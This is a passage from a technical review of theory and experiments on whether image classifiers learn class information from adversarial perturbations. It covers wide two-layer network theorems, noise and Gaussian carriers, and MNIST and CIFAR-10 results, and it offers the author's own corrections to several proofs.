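The weighted sum can be as long as order T_f√d, so Kumano and colleagues conclude that longer training and more dimensions make perturbations carry more class information. Its actual length depends on the data. In the earlier example of 1,000 orthogonal pictures with 10,000 values each, the sum has a length of about 1.05 when T_f = 1, not much more than the remainder. Kumano and colleagues point out that orthogonal pictures don't cancel one another, so the perturbation preserves every picture and label. But the sum also shrinks as such pictures are added, because they share no pattern. If the pictures in a class do share a pattern, the average keeps it however many there are.

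The remainder is unrelated to the classes, but it can still fool the source classifier. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one gradient step can fool most two-layer networks with random, untrained weights. Theorem 3.3 is therefore compatible with the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues describe, since a briefly trained source classifier's perturbations would consist mostly of ξₙ.

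The notation also omits large constants, so the theorem is a guide to trends but not to sizes. At δ = 0.01, the proof's explicit bound on the length of ξₙ is at least 170, whereas a 784-pixel image with values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 28.

### A missing term in the gradient

The proof also leaves out an effect that doesn't vanish in wide networks. Apart from the starting values and a small contribution from the biases, the trained network's output on an input z is

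(T_f/N) Σₖ yₖ Φ(z, xₖ) ⟨xₖ, z⟩.

A small change in z alters both the inner product and Φ. Theorem 3.3 includes only the change in the inner product. The change in Φ comes from hidden units so close to zero that training switches them on or off. There are roughly dT_f√m of these, so their share of the m units shrinks as the network gets wider, but their number grows and their combined effect on the gradient remains. The formal proof allows a constant times √m units to switch and includes their effect in the bounded remainder, although that constant has to grow with dT_f.

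The correction is moderate. For a ReLU network and two pictures of length √d with a cosine similarity of 0.5, it raises the weight of xₖ from about 0.39 to 0.45 and subtracts a multiple of xₙ. Both are training pictures, so the perturbation is still mostly a weighted sum of training pictures, as the theorem concludes. But the theorem's exact weights and its bound on the remainder do not hold in general.

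### Training on perturbations alone

Kumano and colleagues then ask when the new classifier gives the same answer as the source classifier. In *scenario (a)*, the new classifier trains on the perturbations alone, with no picture underneath. Each rₙ has a target label tₙ, drawn as +1 or −1 with equal probability. Theorem 3.4 uses two functions of the test input z:

f̂(z) = (1/N) Σₙ yₙ Φ(xₙ, z) ⟨xₙ, z⟩

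ĝ(z) = (1/N²) Σₙ Φ(rₙ, z) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) ⟨xₖ, z⟩.

The first is what the source classifier learned about z, per unit of training time. In the second, the inner sum measures how well z matches the weighted sum inside one perturbation, and the outer sum averages this over all perturbations. As in T₂, the target labels in front of the terms cancel.

If three conditions hold, the two classifiers give z the same label with probability at least 1 − δ. Constant and logarithmic factors are omitted.

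- First margin condition: |f̂(z)| > 1 + 1/T_f.
- Second margin condition: |ĝ(z)| > 1/T_f + (√d/ε)(1/T_g + 1/√N).
- Agreement condition: f̂(z) and ĝ(z) have the same sign.

The margin conditions require z to be far enough from both decision boundaries that the learned signal outweighs everything else in the two networks.

| Term | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/T_f in the first condition | The source classifier's random starting output | Longer source training |
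| 1 in the first condition | Changes to the source classifier's biases | Nothing in this list; f̂ has to be larger |
| 1/T_f in the second condition | The remainder ξₙ inside each perturbation | Longer source training |
| √d/(εT_g) | The new classifier's random starting output | Larger ε, longer new training |
| √d/(ε√N) | Chance imbalance among the target labels, acting through the biases | Larger ε, more data |

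A larger ε can't remove the 1/T_f term, because it enlarges the remainder inside the perturbation along with the useful part. Longer training can't remove the 1/√N term. Increasing the dimension d helps with all the terms if ε grows in proportion to √d, as it usually does in practice, because the right-hand sides then stay constant while f̂ and ĝ can grow in proportion to d. Whether they do depends on whether z has something in common with the pictures of one class.

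That dependence comes from allowing any distribution. The earlier theory restricted the whole training set, while this one sets conditions on each test input, and some distributions will have few inputs that meet them. The theory guarantees agreement with the source classifier's predictions, including its mistakes, rather than accuracy.

### The agreement condition

The functions f̂ and ĝ combine the same inner products with different weights. If Φ were constant, they would be proportional and would always agree in sign. For a leaky ReLU with γ close to 1, Φ is almost constant, so the condition is easy to meet. In general, Kumano and colleagues show that agreement follows if

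|Σₙ yₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩| / Σₙ λₙ|⟨xₙ, z⟩| > (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

Each λₙ lies between 0.34 and 1 and depends on how similar the pictures are. The inequality has to hold for the least favourable set of these values. The left side is large if z resembles the pictures of one class but not those of the other, and small if the training pictures give conflicting evidence about z.

This test is hard to pass with ordinary pixel values, because nearly all inner products between pictures are then positive and the two classes contribute with opposite signs. Suppose the classes have equal numbers of pictures, and the inner products average 50 with z's own class and 30 with the other. The ratio is then 20/80 = 0.25 if every λₙ is 1, and at most 0.74 if every λₙ is 0.34. A ReLU network has γ = 0 and needs a ratio above 1, so it fails, but a leaky ReLU with γ above 0.6 would pass. The test is sufficient but not necessary,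 so f̂ and ĝ may still agree when z fails it.

### The cost of mislabelled pictures

In *scenario (b)*, the new classifier trains on the perturbed pictures xₙ + rₙ, as in the original experiments. Theorem 3.5 has the same three conditions, with two changes. In ĝ, the perturbed picture replaces the perturbation inside Φ. In the second margin condition, 1/√N becomes

√(Σₙ(⟨xₙ, z⟩ + 1)²) / N.

The 1 inside the bracket comes from the biases, and the inner product comes from the visible content of the mislabelled picture. Without the inner products, the expression is √N/N, or 1/√N again. The expression is thus the typical size of a sum in which each training picture shifts the answer on z towards a randomly chosen label, and these shifts mostly cancel.

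For example, suppose z has an inner product of 40 with each of 12,000 training pictures. The term is then 41/√12,000, or 0.37, in scenario (b), compared with 0.009 in scenario (a). The visible content makes the term 41 times larger. The experimenter would need 41² times as many pictures, or about 20 million, to reduce it to 0.009.

Increasing the dimension d no longer makes the term smaller relative to ĝ. Inner products can be as large as order d, so the term can reach order d/√N and grow as fast as ĝ. Only more data or a larger ε reduces its relative size. Kumano and colleagues therefore conclude that scenario (b) needs more training pictures than scenario (a).

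The identity loss weights every picture equally, so the weights cannot adjust to cancel the perturbations' benefit, as they did in the orthogonal model. The proof overlooks that the target label still affects Φ slightly, through the perturbed picture. For inputs that aren't near-copies of training pictures, a direct estimate puts this effect well below the perturbations' own contribution.

Kumano and colleagues also prove general versions, Theorems D.17 and D.18, for any choice of target labels and any differentiable loss that never decreases as the fit gets worse. In these versions, each picture has a weight that depends on how well the network fitted it during training. The second margin condition still includes the weighted sum of the mislabelled pictures, which has to be small enough. For the logistic loss, the theorem therefore covers only cases where the cancellation is too weak to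 matter.

### Flipped labels and robust features

The general version technically covers deterministic relabelling, but a short calculation shows that it would succeed only with large perturbations. Treat Φ as constant, ignore the biases and starting values, and let μ be the average of yₙxₙ over the training set. If the two classes are equally large, the length of μ is half the distance between the average +1 picture and the average −1 picture. Every perturbation is then ±εμ/‖μ‖. If every label is flipped, the new classifier's output on z is proportional to

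(ε/‖μ‖ − 1) · ⟨μ, z⟩.

The first term comes from the perturbations, and the −1 comes from the mislabelled pictures. The new classifier agrees with the source classifier only if ε is greater than ‖μ‖.

The same threshold separates robust features from non-robust ones. The feature here is the inner product with μ/‖μ‖, which averages ‖μ‖ on the training images when multiplied by the correct label. An attack of size ε can lower that average by exactly ε, so the feature is robust if ε is below ‖μ‖. Random relabelling can still succeed in that case, given enough data, but only through the leakage that Goh measured.

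The threshold is low. If the average pictures of two CIFAR-10 classes differ by just 0.02 at each of their 3,072 values, ‖μ‖ is 0.55, which exceeds the L2 limit of 0.5 in the relabelling experiments. A network of this kind would then misclassify most frogs after deterministic relabelling, whereas the deep network of Ilyas and colleagues got 43.7% right. The theorems for random labels therefore show that a new classifier can learn from class information in perturbations, but not that this information consists of non-robust features, which the feature hypothesis requires.

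### Tests on two-class image tasks

Kumano and colleagues tested both scenarios on the digits 1 and 2 from MNIST and on T-shirts and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST. The standard network had 100 hidden units with ReLU activation and trained with the identity loss for 100 steps, each using the whole dataset. The standard perturbation size ε was 0.14 in the L2 norm, which is a change of only 0.005 per pixel if spread evenly over the 784 pixels.

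They measured the new classifier's accuracy on clean versions of the training pictures and its agreement with the source classifier on the test pictures. On these two tasks they varied five things:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Perturbation size ε | up to 0.14, or 1.4 in scenario (b) with the logistic loss |
| Hidden units | 10 to 1,000 |
| Slope γ | 0 to 0.99 |
| Source training | 1 to 100 steps |
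| New training | up to 100 steps |

Only the experiments on artificial Gaussian data varied the dimension and the number of training examples. In those experiments, more dimensions made the two classifiers more similar, and a sufficiently wide network made the result more stable. The image tasks therefore don't test the prediction that scenario (b) needs more data.

The most useful control is ε = 0 in scenario (b), where the pictures have random labels and no perturbations. Accuracy stayed near 50%, the chance level for two classes. The network therefore learned nothing reliable from the labels that happened to be correct alone.

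In scenario (b), the largest ε the experimenters used with the logistic loss was ten times the largest they used with the identity loss, but in scenario (a) they used the same range for both. We would expect this if the logistic loss gives extra weight to pictures whose visible content conflicts with their label. The experimenters don't explain the choice, so this is weak evidence.

Several things limit how much the tests can confirm. Kumano and colleagues trained with several learning rates for each setting, kept the best result, and did not measure error bars. Both pairs of classes are easy to tell apart. The networks also had 1,000 units or fewer, far below the width the theory requires. One hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.01 correspond to a training time of roughly 1, for which the width condition requires millions of units. Either the condition is much stricter than necessary or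 the networks succeed for reasons outside the proof.

### Deeper networks and learned features

Kumano and colleagues name their use of a wide two-layer network as their main limitation. Lazy training leaves the network's random hidden units almost unchanged, so it cannot learn detectors for fur, eyes or wheels. The only class information in its perturbations comes from the pixel values of the training images. Attacks on deep networks presumably exploit more abstract patterns.

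Lazy training also can't describe one of the most informative experimental comparisons, in which a new network learned much less from an adversarially trained source classifier's perturbations than from an ordinary one's. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Wang and colleagues that lazily trained networks remain vulnerable to attack, and argues that theory has to move beyond lazy training. If lazily trained networks can't be robust, no version of Theorem 3.5 can explain this difference.

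Theories of networks that do learn features supply part of what is missing. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) studies a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data that contain both robust and non-robust features. It proves that the network mainly learns the non-robust features under ordinary training, that attacks then work against those features, and that adversarial training shifts learning towards the robust ones. For such data, this supports the assumption in the earlier paper by Kumano and colleagues that the source classifier relies on non-robust parts of a picture. But the 2024 paper is about adversarial training, so it doesn't establish whether a new classifier would learn the same parts from mislabelled pictures.

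Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as a different cause of adversarial perturbations. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units, so the features' directions overlap and changing one feature disturbs others. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed superposition. In an 18-layer network, they tested only whether adversarial training changed superposition. The wide-network theory can't be used to decide between this account and the feature hypothesis, because superposition concerns the features a network learns and a lazily trained network hardly learns any.

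## Noise and synthetic data as substitutes for the unknown data distribution

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of natural photographs, only samples such as CIFAR-10, so researchers can't calculate exactly how often a new photograph will meet the conditions of a theorem, such as those about wide networks. Random noise and other synthetic data have known distributions, so a theorist can work out the lengths of the input vectors, how similar they are to one another and how accurate the best possible classifier would be. An experimenter can also change the number of dimensions or draw unlimited new examples.

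Natural images have another drawback as carriers. Kumano and colleagues point out that a photograph of a frog with the target label "horse" may also show a horse in the background, so the label can be partly right for reasons unrelated to the perturbation. Random relabelling cancels most such coincidences, but noise images avoid them because they contain no objects that could match the label.

Synthetic data can replace natural data at three points in an experiment:

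- The carriers can be noise, even if the perturbations come from a classifier of real photographs.
- The source classifier can train on synthetic data, so that researchers know which patterns its perturbations could contain.
- The inputs on which researchers compare the two classifiers can be synthetic, which gives them any number of new ones.

Noise carriers still allow a test of the feature hypothesis if the source classifier was trained on photographs and the test data are photographs. If the source classifier was trained on synthetic data, its perturbations can't contain patterns from photographs, and any conclusion about photographs is an analogy. Theorists often accept this limitation. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), for example, studies equally likely bit strings and measures a perturbation by the number of bits it flips. Theorists hope that limits on robust learning for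 such simple distributions will eventually help explain broader problems.

### Theorems for noise carriers

In their paper on nearly orthogonal data, Kumano and colleagues also analyse perturbations added to noise. Each of the N_adv noise images Xₙ has d values, drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Its target label tₙ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The source classifier was trained on N natural images xₙ with labels yₙ, so the perturbation is again εtₙu, where u points along the weighted sum of the natural images.

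Theorem 4.3 gives the new network's answer on an input z as the sign of

Σₙ λ′ₙtₙ⟨Xₙ, z⟩ / Σₙ λ′ₙ + ε · Σₙ λₙyₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩ / ‖Σₙ λₙyₙxₙ‖.

The second term, the perturbation term, is the same as for natural carriers. The first term has noise images in place of the mislabelled pictures, so the network can't learn a wrong rule about visible frogs from it.

High-dimensional noise is convenient because noise images are nearly orthogonal to each other without any special arrangement. With 10,000 values, a uniform noise image has a length of about 58, and the cosine of the angle between two such images is typically about 0.01. The theorem uses three properties of this kind, each with a probability of at least 99.8%. The natural training images must still be nearly orthogonal, but only so that the formula for the perturbation applies.

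Theorem 4.4 compares the two terms for large d. It assumes that d is greater than N_adv², that z has a length of order √d, and that the source classifier's boundary function Σₙ λₙyₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩ does not shrink towards zero. Apart from logarithmic factors, the stated bounds are

noise term: at most of order √d / N_adv

perturbation term: at least of order d / √(N_adv · N).

If N_adv is also at least N, and both d and N_adv are large enough, the new network and the source classifier give z the same label with probability at least 99.99%. With noise carriers, this result also covers near-copies of training pictures, which the theorem for natural carriers excluded. The new network can therefore classify all of the source classifier's training pictures correctly (Corollary 4.5), although it was not trained on any natural pictures.

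The assumption about the boundary function excludes inputs unrelated to the training pictures. For a fresh noise image, the function's typical size is √(N/d), which shrinks as d grows. The theorem therefore guarantees agreement on inputs where the source classifier has some basis for choosing a class, but not on arbitrary noise.

An appendix extends the result from uniform to *sub-Gaussian* noise. A random number X with mean zero is sub-Gaussian if, for some σ, the average of exp(sX) is at most exp(σ²s²/2) for every s, which means that large values are at least about as rare as under a normal distribution. Gaussian noise and all bounded noise meet this condition. The proof assumes that the values are independent and each have variance 1. Lengths and inner products then grow at the same rates as for uniform noise, so the same conclusions follow. The extension doesn't cover natural images,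 because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

### A correction to the growth rates

The bound on the noise term appears to be too small. If z has length √d, its inner product with a uniform noise image is typically about √(d/3). Averaging N_adv of these with random signs gives about √(d/(3N_adv)), which exceeds the stated bound by a factor of order √N_adv. In deriving the bound, Kumano and colleagues write that a sum is of order 1/d, but the lemma they use supports a bound of order 1. They reject the larger estimate because, they say, it ignores the near-orthogonality of the noise images, but near-orthogonality doesn't make the images' inner products with z smaller.

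The theorem's conclusion still holds after the correction. At the largest permitted ε, the perturbation term exceeds the noise term by a factor of order √(d/N), which still grows when d > N_adv² and N_adv ≥ N. However, adding noise images no longer increases that factor unless ε stays fixed, because the permitted ε shrinks as their number grows.

Noise carriers also avoid most of the cancellation that undermines the formula for natural carriers, whose perturbations are combinations of the carriers themselves. The noise images account for only about N_adv/d of the perturbation's squared length, so in the linear limit the network loses only about that share of the perturbations' effect. This loss is negligible if d is greater than N_adv².

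Theorem 4.3 requires the input dimension d to be much larger than the number of noise images, N_adv. For γ close to 1, the explicit inequality behind the theorem requires d to be at least about 160 · ln(1000N_adv) · N_adv². Inputs with 10,000 values satisfy this for at most two noise images. A set of 10,000 noise images would need inputs with about 260 billion values each.

### Recovering random labels from noise

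Kumano and colleagues tested the theory on networks with one hidden layer. They replaced the natural images with uniform noise, randomly labelled +1 or −1, and trained a source classifier that learned these labels perfectly. They then added L2 perturbations from this classifier to a separate set of noise images and trained a new network on those. The table gives the new network's accuracy on the source classifier's training data.

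| Values per input (d) | Noise images (N_adv) | With perturbations | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 63% | 49% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 69% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 80% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 52% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 54% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 65% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99% | 50% |

The perturbations evidently transmitted almost all the random labels when d and N_adv were both 10,000, as Corollary 4.5 describes. The new network recovered the labels that the source classifier had memorised. The score doesn't measure generalisation, because the original labels were random and there was no class for either network to recognise in new data.

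The result also lies outside the theorem's conditions, because with 10,000 noise images, d > N_adv² would require inputs with more than 100 million values. Either the conditions are much stricter than necessary or the networks succeed for a reason the proof doesn't cover.

A rough calculation from the formula supports the view that the conditions are too strict. If all the weights are equal and z is one of the source classifier's training examples, the perturbation term divided by the typical noise term is

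ε · √(3N_adv/N),

and the expected accuracy is Φ of this ratio. More noise images raise it because the noise averages out, and higher dimensions raise it if ε grows in proportion to √d, as it usually does in practice. An accuracy of 63% corresponds to a ratio of 0.33 and 99% to a ratio of 2.33. The ratio thus rose about sevenfold between d = 100 and d = 10,000, where the calculation predicts tenfold. Between 100 and 10,000 noise images it rose sixfold, again against a prediction of ten. The formula seems to describe the trend well beyond the range in which Kumano and colleagues prove it.

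### Digits, clothes and photographs

Noise carriers test the feature hypothesis more directly when the source classifier learns from real images. Kumano and colleagues ran this test on three datasets, drawing each noise image's target label from all ten classes. The rows for natural carriers repeat their results under random relabelling.

| Dataset | Carrier | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
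| MNIST | Natural images | 28.4% | 92.9% | 89.1% |
| MNIST | Noise | 33.2% | 27.9% | 31.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Natural images | 10.5% | 54.8% | 61.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 26.2% | 30.2% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Natural images | 54.9% | 77.1% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 9.87% | 10.2% | 9.74% |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the new networks scored about three times as high as guessing, although they had trained only on noise images with perturbations added. Nothing visible in the noise could have helped them. However, a perturbation can contain a faint trace of a visible digit, so using noise images doesn't rule out the leakage of robust features that Goh measured.

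Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was no better than guessing. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise differs too much from natural images for a classifier to extract features from it that also work on photographs. Perturbations computed on noise may lack the patterns found in those computed on photographs, or the patterns may be present but the new network may learn to recognise them only against a background of noise. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by computing perturbations on photographs and adding them to noise images.

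The flat-boundary theory doesn't predict the first failure, because its perturbations don't depend on the input they are added to. But a deep network's gradient can be quite different at a photograph than at a noise image.

Noise can be a useful starting point for CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues' contrastive networks reached 60.02% accuracy after training on altered noise images. The alteration reproduced a network's whole internal response instead of raising one label's score, which may explain why it worked.

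A network can fit perturbed noise easily without having learned class features. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2022) reports that perturbations paired with their target labels are almost linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can sort nearly all of them by label. It proves this for two-layer networks with random starting values, and finds that the perturbations are easy to fit whether the network that generated them is nearly random or fully trained. A source network that has learned nothing about the classes can therefore still produce perturbations that another network quickly learns to label. Accuracy on natural test data is the relevant measure, and perturbations from an untrained source network would be a useful control.

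In Kitkana and Arora's 2026 distillation experiment, a student trained only on noise images recognised MNIST digits better than the networks in the table that were trained on perturbed noise. However, the student started with the same parameter values as its teacher.

### Gaussian data with and without a class difference

In their later paper on wide networks, Kumano and colleagues used two Gaussian datasets in which each of the d values has independent noise with variance 1. The *zero-mean* dataset has random labels and no difference between the classes. In the *mean-shifted* dataset, every value averages 0.3 in the +1 class and −0.3 in the −1 class.

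These datasets serve as training data and as inputs for comparison. Kumano and colleagues drew 1,000 new samples from the same distribution to measure prediction agreement. For the zero-mean dataset, agreement is the only meaningful test on new data, because a new sample has no correct label.

The datasets also include cases that the orthogonal theory excludes. Two mean-shifted inputs from the same class have an average cosine of about 0.08 in any dimension, and even zero-mean Gaussian data are not orthogonal enough when there are many more examples than dimensions.

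The next table shows the standard settings. Its last column gives the length of the average of yₙxₙ over the training set, calculated directly. For a wide network, the perturbation points roughly along that average, so the average's length measures how strongly the perturbation's pattern already appears in the clean training data.

| Dataset | New classifier trains on | d | Examples | ε | Pattern in clean data |
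|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-shifted | perturbations alone | 100 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| Mean-shifted | perturbed inputs | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.7 | 21.2 |
| Zero-mean | perturbations alone | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Zero-mean | perturbed inputs | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 1.0 |

The experimenters used a much larger ε when the new classifier trained on whole perturbed inputs. Spread evenly across the input, the perturbation changed each value by 0.01 instead of 0.001 for the mean-shifted data, and by 0.1 instead of 0.001 for the zero-mean data. This fits the theory's prediction that mislabelled carriers make learning harder, though the experimenters chose these settings and did not measure a threshold.

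Neither dataset reproduces the non-robust features that the feature hypothesis describes. In the mean-shifted data, the class difference is 30 times as strong as the perturbation in the second row. The perturbation therefore can't reverse the class difference, and a new classifier can learn that difference only as a leaked robust feature. In the last row, the perturbation is ten times as strong as the pattern it follows, but that pattern comes from chance differences within one training set and is not predictive on new data.

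Accuracy on the mean-shifted data is also easy to misread. The best classifier takes the sign of the sum of all the values and is right with probability Φ(0.3√d). This is 83% for d = 10 and 99.9% for d = 100, so part of any improvement at higher dimensions comes from the task getting easier. If a linear classifier's weights have a cosine of c with the best direction, its accuracy is Φ(0.3c√d). At d = 5,000, a cosine of only 0.1 gives 98%, so two classifiers can both be nearly perfect on this dataset even if their weights are very different.

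### A warning from Gaussian data

*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) describes a case where results on Gaussian data don't carry over to images. In this case, adversarial training keeps the original labels but perturbs the inputs so much that the training data look mislabelled. If the +1 class averages 1, the −1 class averages −1, and the attacker can move each input by 20, a typical +1 input ends up at −19 but keeps the label +1.

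A linear classifier can still learn the right answer. In one dimension it has a single weight θ, and its answer is correct as often as possible whenever θ is positive. With the linear loss −y · θx, an average training step is

θ → θ + η(μ − ε · sign(θ)),

where μ is the average of the +1 class and η is the learning rate. If ε is larger than μ, a positive θ falls by η(ε − μ) at each step and a negative one rises by η(ε + μ). Upward steps are longer than downward ones, so θ spends more of its time above zero. Hayes gives an example with μ = 1, ε = 1.5 and η = 0.5. Starting just above zero, θ goes to −0.25, then to 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and back to the start, and is positive five times out of six.

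In the one-dimensional experiment, test accuracy was 84.06% at ε = 20 and 84.12% without perturbations, and the highest possible was 84.13%. But by the step rule above, θ is positive only (ε + μ)/(2ε) of the time, which is 52.5% at ε = 20. If training had stopped when θ was negative, accuracy would have been about 16%. The high accuracy at ε = 20 therefore shows that θ was positive when training stopped, but is weak evidence that the classifier learned reliably.

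With 100 dimensions, the classifiers reached perfect accuracy for ε up to 4. At ε = 10, average accuracy was between 80% and 90% for two of the three losses, but for the third it fluctuated between 0% and 100% during training.

Hayes also adversarially trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with L∞ limits of 127/255 and 255/255, but its accuracy never rose above 10%. The classifier in the Gaussian problem had been able to learn from apparently mislabelled data because that problem is simple, and a weight only needs the right sign.

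This experiment doesn't test perturbation learning, so it doesn't contradict the results of Kumano and colleagues. The warning still applies to them, because their mean-shifted dataset has the same form and their identity loss is the same as Hayes's linear loss. Hayes also points out that a linear classifier with this loss can't learn a boundary that has to lie away from zero, because the two classes pull its constant term equally in opposite directions, so on average it doesn't move. This weakness doesn't show with Gaussian classes centred on opposite sides of zero, but it does with images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, because both class averages are positive.

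### Image and perturbation in a trained classifier's output

The failure of noise carriers on CIFAR-10 raises the question of whether a deep network's perturbation means anything apart from the image it was made for. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (a different team from the one that trained networks on random labels) studied this in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020). They gave a trained classifier the image, the perturbation and their sum as separate inputs, and measured influence on that classifier's output, not on what a new classifier learns.

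They recorded the *logits*, the scores for all classes before the network converts them into probabilities, for the image, the perturbation and their sum. They calculated the Pearson correlation of the sum's logits with the image's logits and with the perturbation's logits. The correlation is 1 if two lists of scores have a perfect increasing linear relationship, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. They treated the input with the higher correlation as the dominant one.

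To check the measure, they added together 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet images and classified the sums with VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same class as one of the two images. That image had the higher correlation in 96% of these cases. The average correlations were 0.74 for the dominant image and 0.27 for the other. In the remaining pairs, where the sum got a new class, the averages were closer together, at 0.63 and 0.33.

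The results depended on the kind of perturbation. A *universal* perturbation is a single pattern that changes the classifier's answer on most images. When Zhang and colleagues added a universal perturbation designed to produce the answer "sea lion" to a photograph, the logits for the combined image followed those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the photograph alone. A person would still see the original photograph, but it acted like background noise in the network. Universal perturbations without a target also dominated the logits, though less strongly.

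When projected gradient descent computed a perturbation for a single image, the image influenced the network's output more than the perturbation did, even though the network misclassified the sum of the two. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation has no independent features of the target class and forms them only when combined with its image. The main examples use one image and one target class, and a supplement gives further cases.

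But correlation over all classes is a poor indicator of which label the network will predict. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes, their scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a perturbation raises only the target's score, by 10. The network will almost certainly predict the target, yet the correlation between the scores before and after is still about 0.95. The photograph would appear dominant even though the perturbation determined the label. The measure's success on pairs of photographs doesn't rule out this problem, because adding a second photograph changes many scores at once.

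The relabelling experiments show that perturbations made for individual images contain patterns a new network can learn. If these patterns form only when the perturbation is added to a photograph, this would help explain why noise carriers work so poorly on CIFAR-10. It would also reveal a gap between the theory and the experiments, because the perturbations in both two-layer theories are universal or nearly universal, while the experiments on real images mostly use image-specific ones.

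### Proxy photographs

Images seemed to act only as background for universal perturbations, so Zhang and colleagues reasoned that they could compute one from almost any images. They replaced the classifier's training images with a *proxy dataset* of unrelated photographs, which need not show any of the classifier's classes. They optimised a single perturbation over many of these photographs to make the classifier assign the target label whichever one it was added to. They report that it performed about as well as perturbations from the best methods that use the original training data.

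The proxy images replace only the carriers. The attacker still needs the trained classifier, which learned from the original data and supplies all the information about the target class. The result supports the view that a classifier's perturbations can contain class patterns independent of the carrier, at least when the method of computing them requires it. Zhang and colleagues tested these perturbations only as attacks, so it remains open whether a new classifier could learn from them.

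In Wallace's distillation experiment, a network learned to recognise digits from pictures of clothing, which suggests that proxy images can also work for training. The clothing pictures were unperturbed, but they shared some of the structure of real images, which noise lacks.

| Substitute | What researchers gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Noise as carriers | No visible content; near-orthogonality in high dimensions | Most of the accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with L2 and L∞ perturbations, and all of it on CIFAR-10 |
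| Noise with random labels as the source's training data | A direct test of whether perturbations transmit training labels | Any classes that new data could share |
| Mean-shifted Gaussian data | Real classes and a known best accuracy | Patterns as varied as those in photographs; a sensitive measure of what the classifier learned |
| Proxy photographs as carriers | Edges, textures and other structure of real images | A known distribution; certainty that the carriers contain no useful content |

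For CIFAR-10, proxy photographs, taken from classes outside the dataset, look like the most promising of these carriers. An experimenter could perturb them toward random CIFAR-10 labels and train a new classifier on them. None of the ten labels would be correct for the visible objects, so the network would have no wrong rule about frogs or horses to learn, and the perturbations would still be added to natural images.
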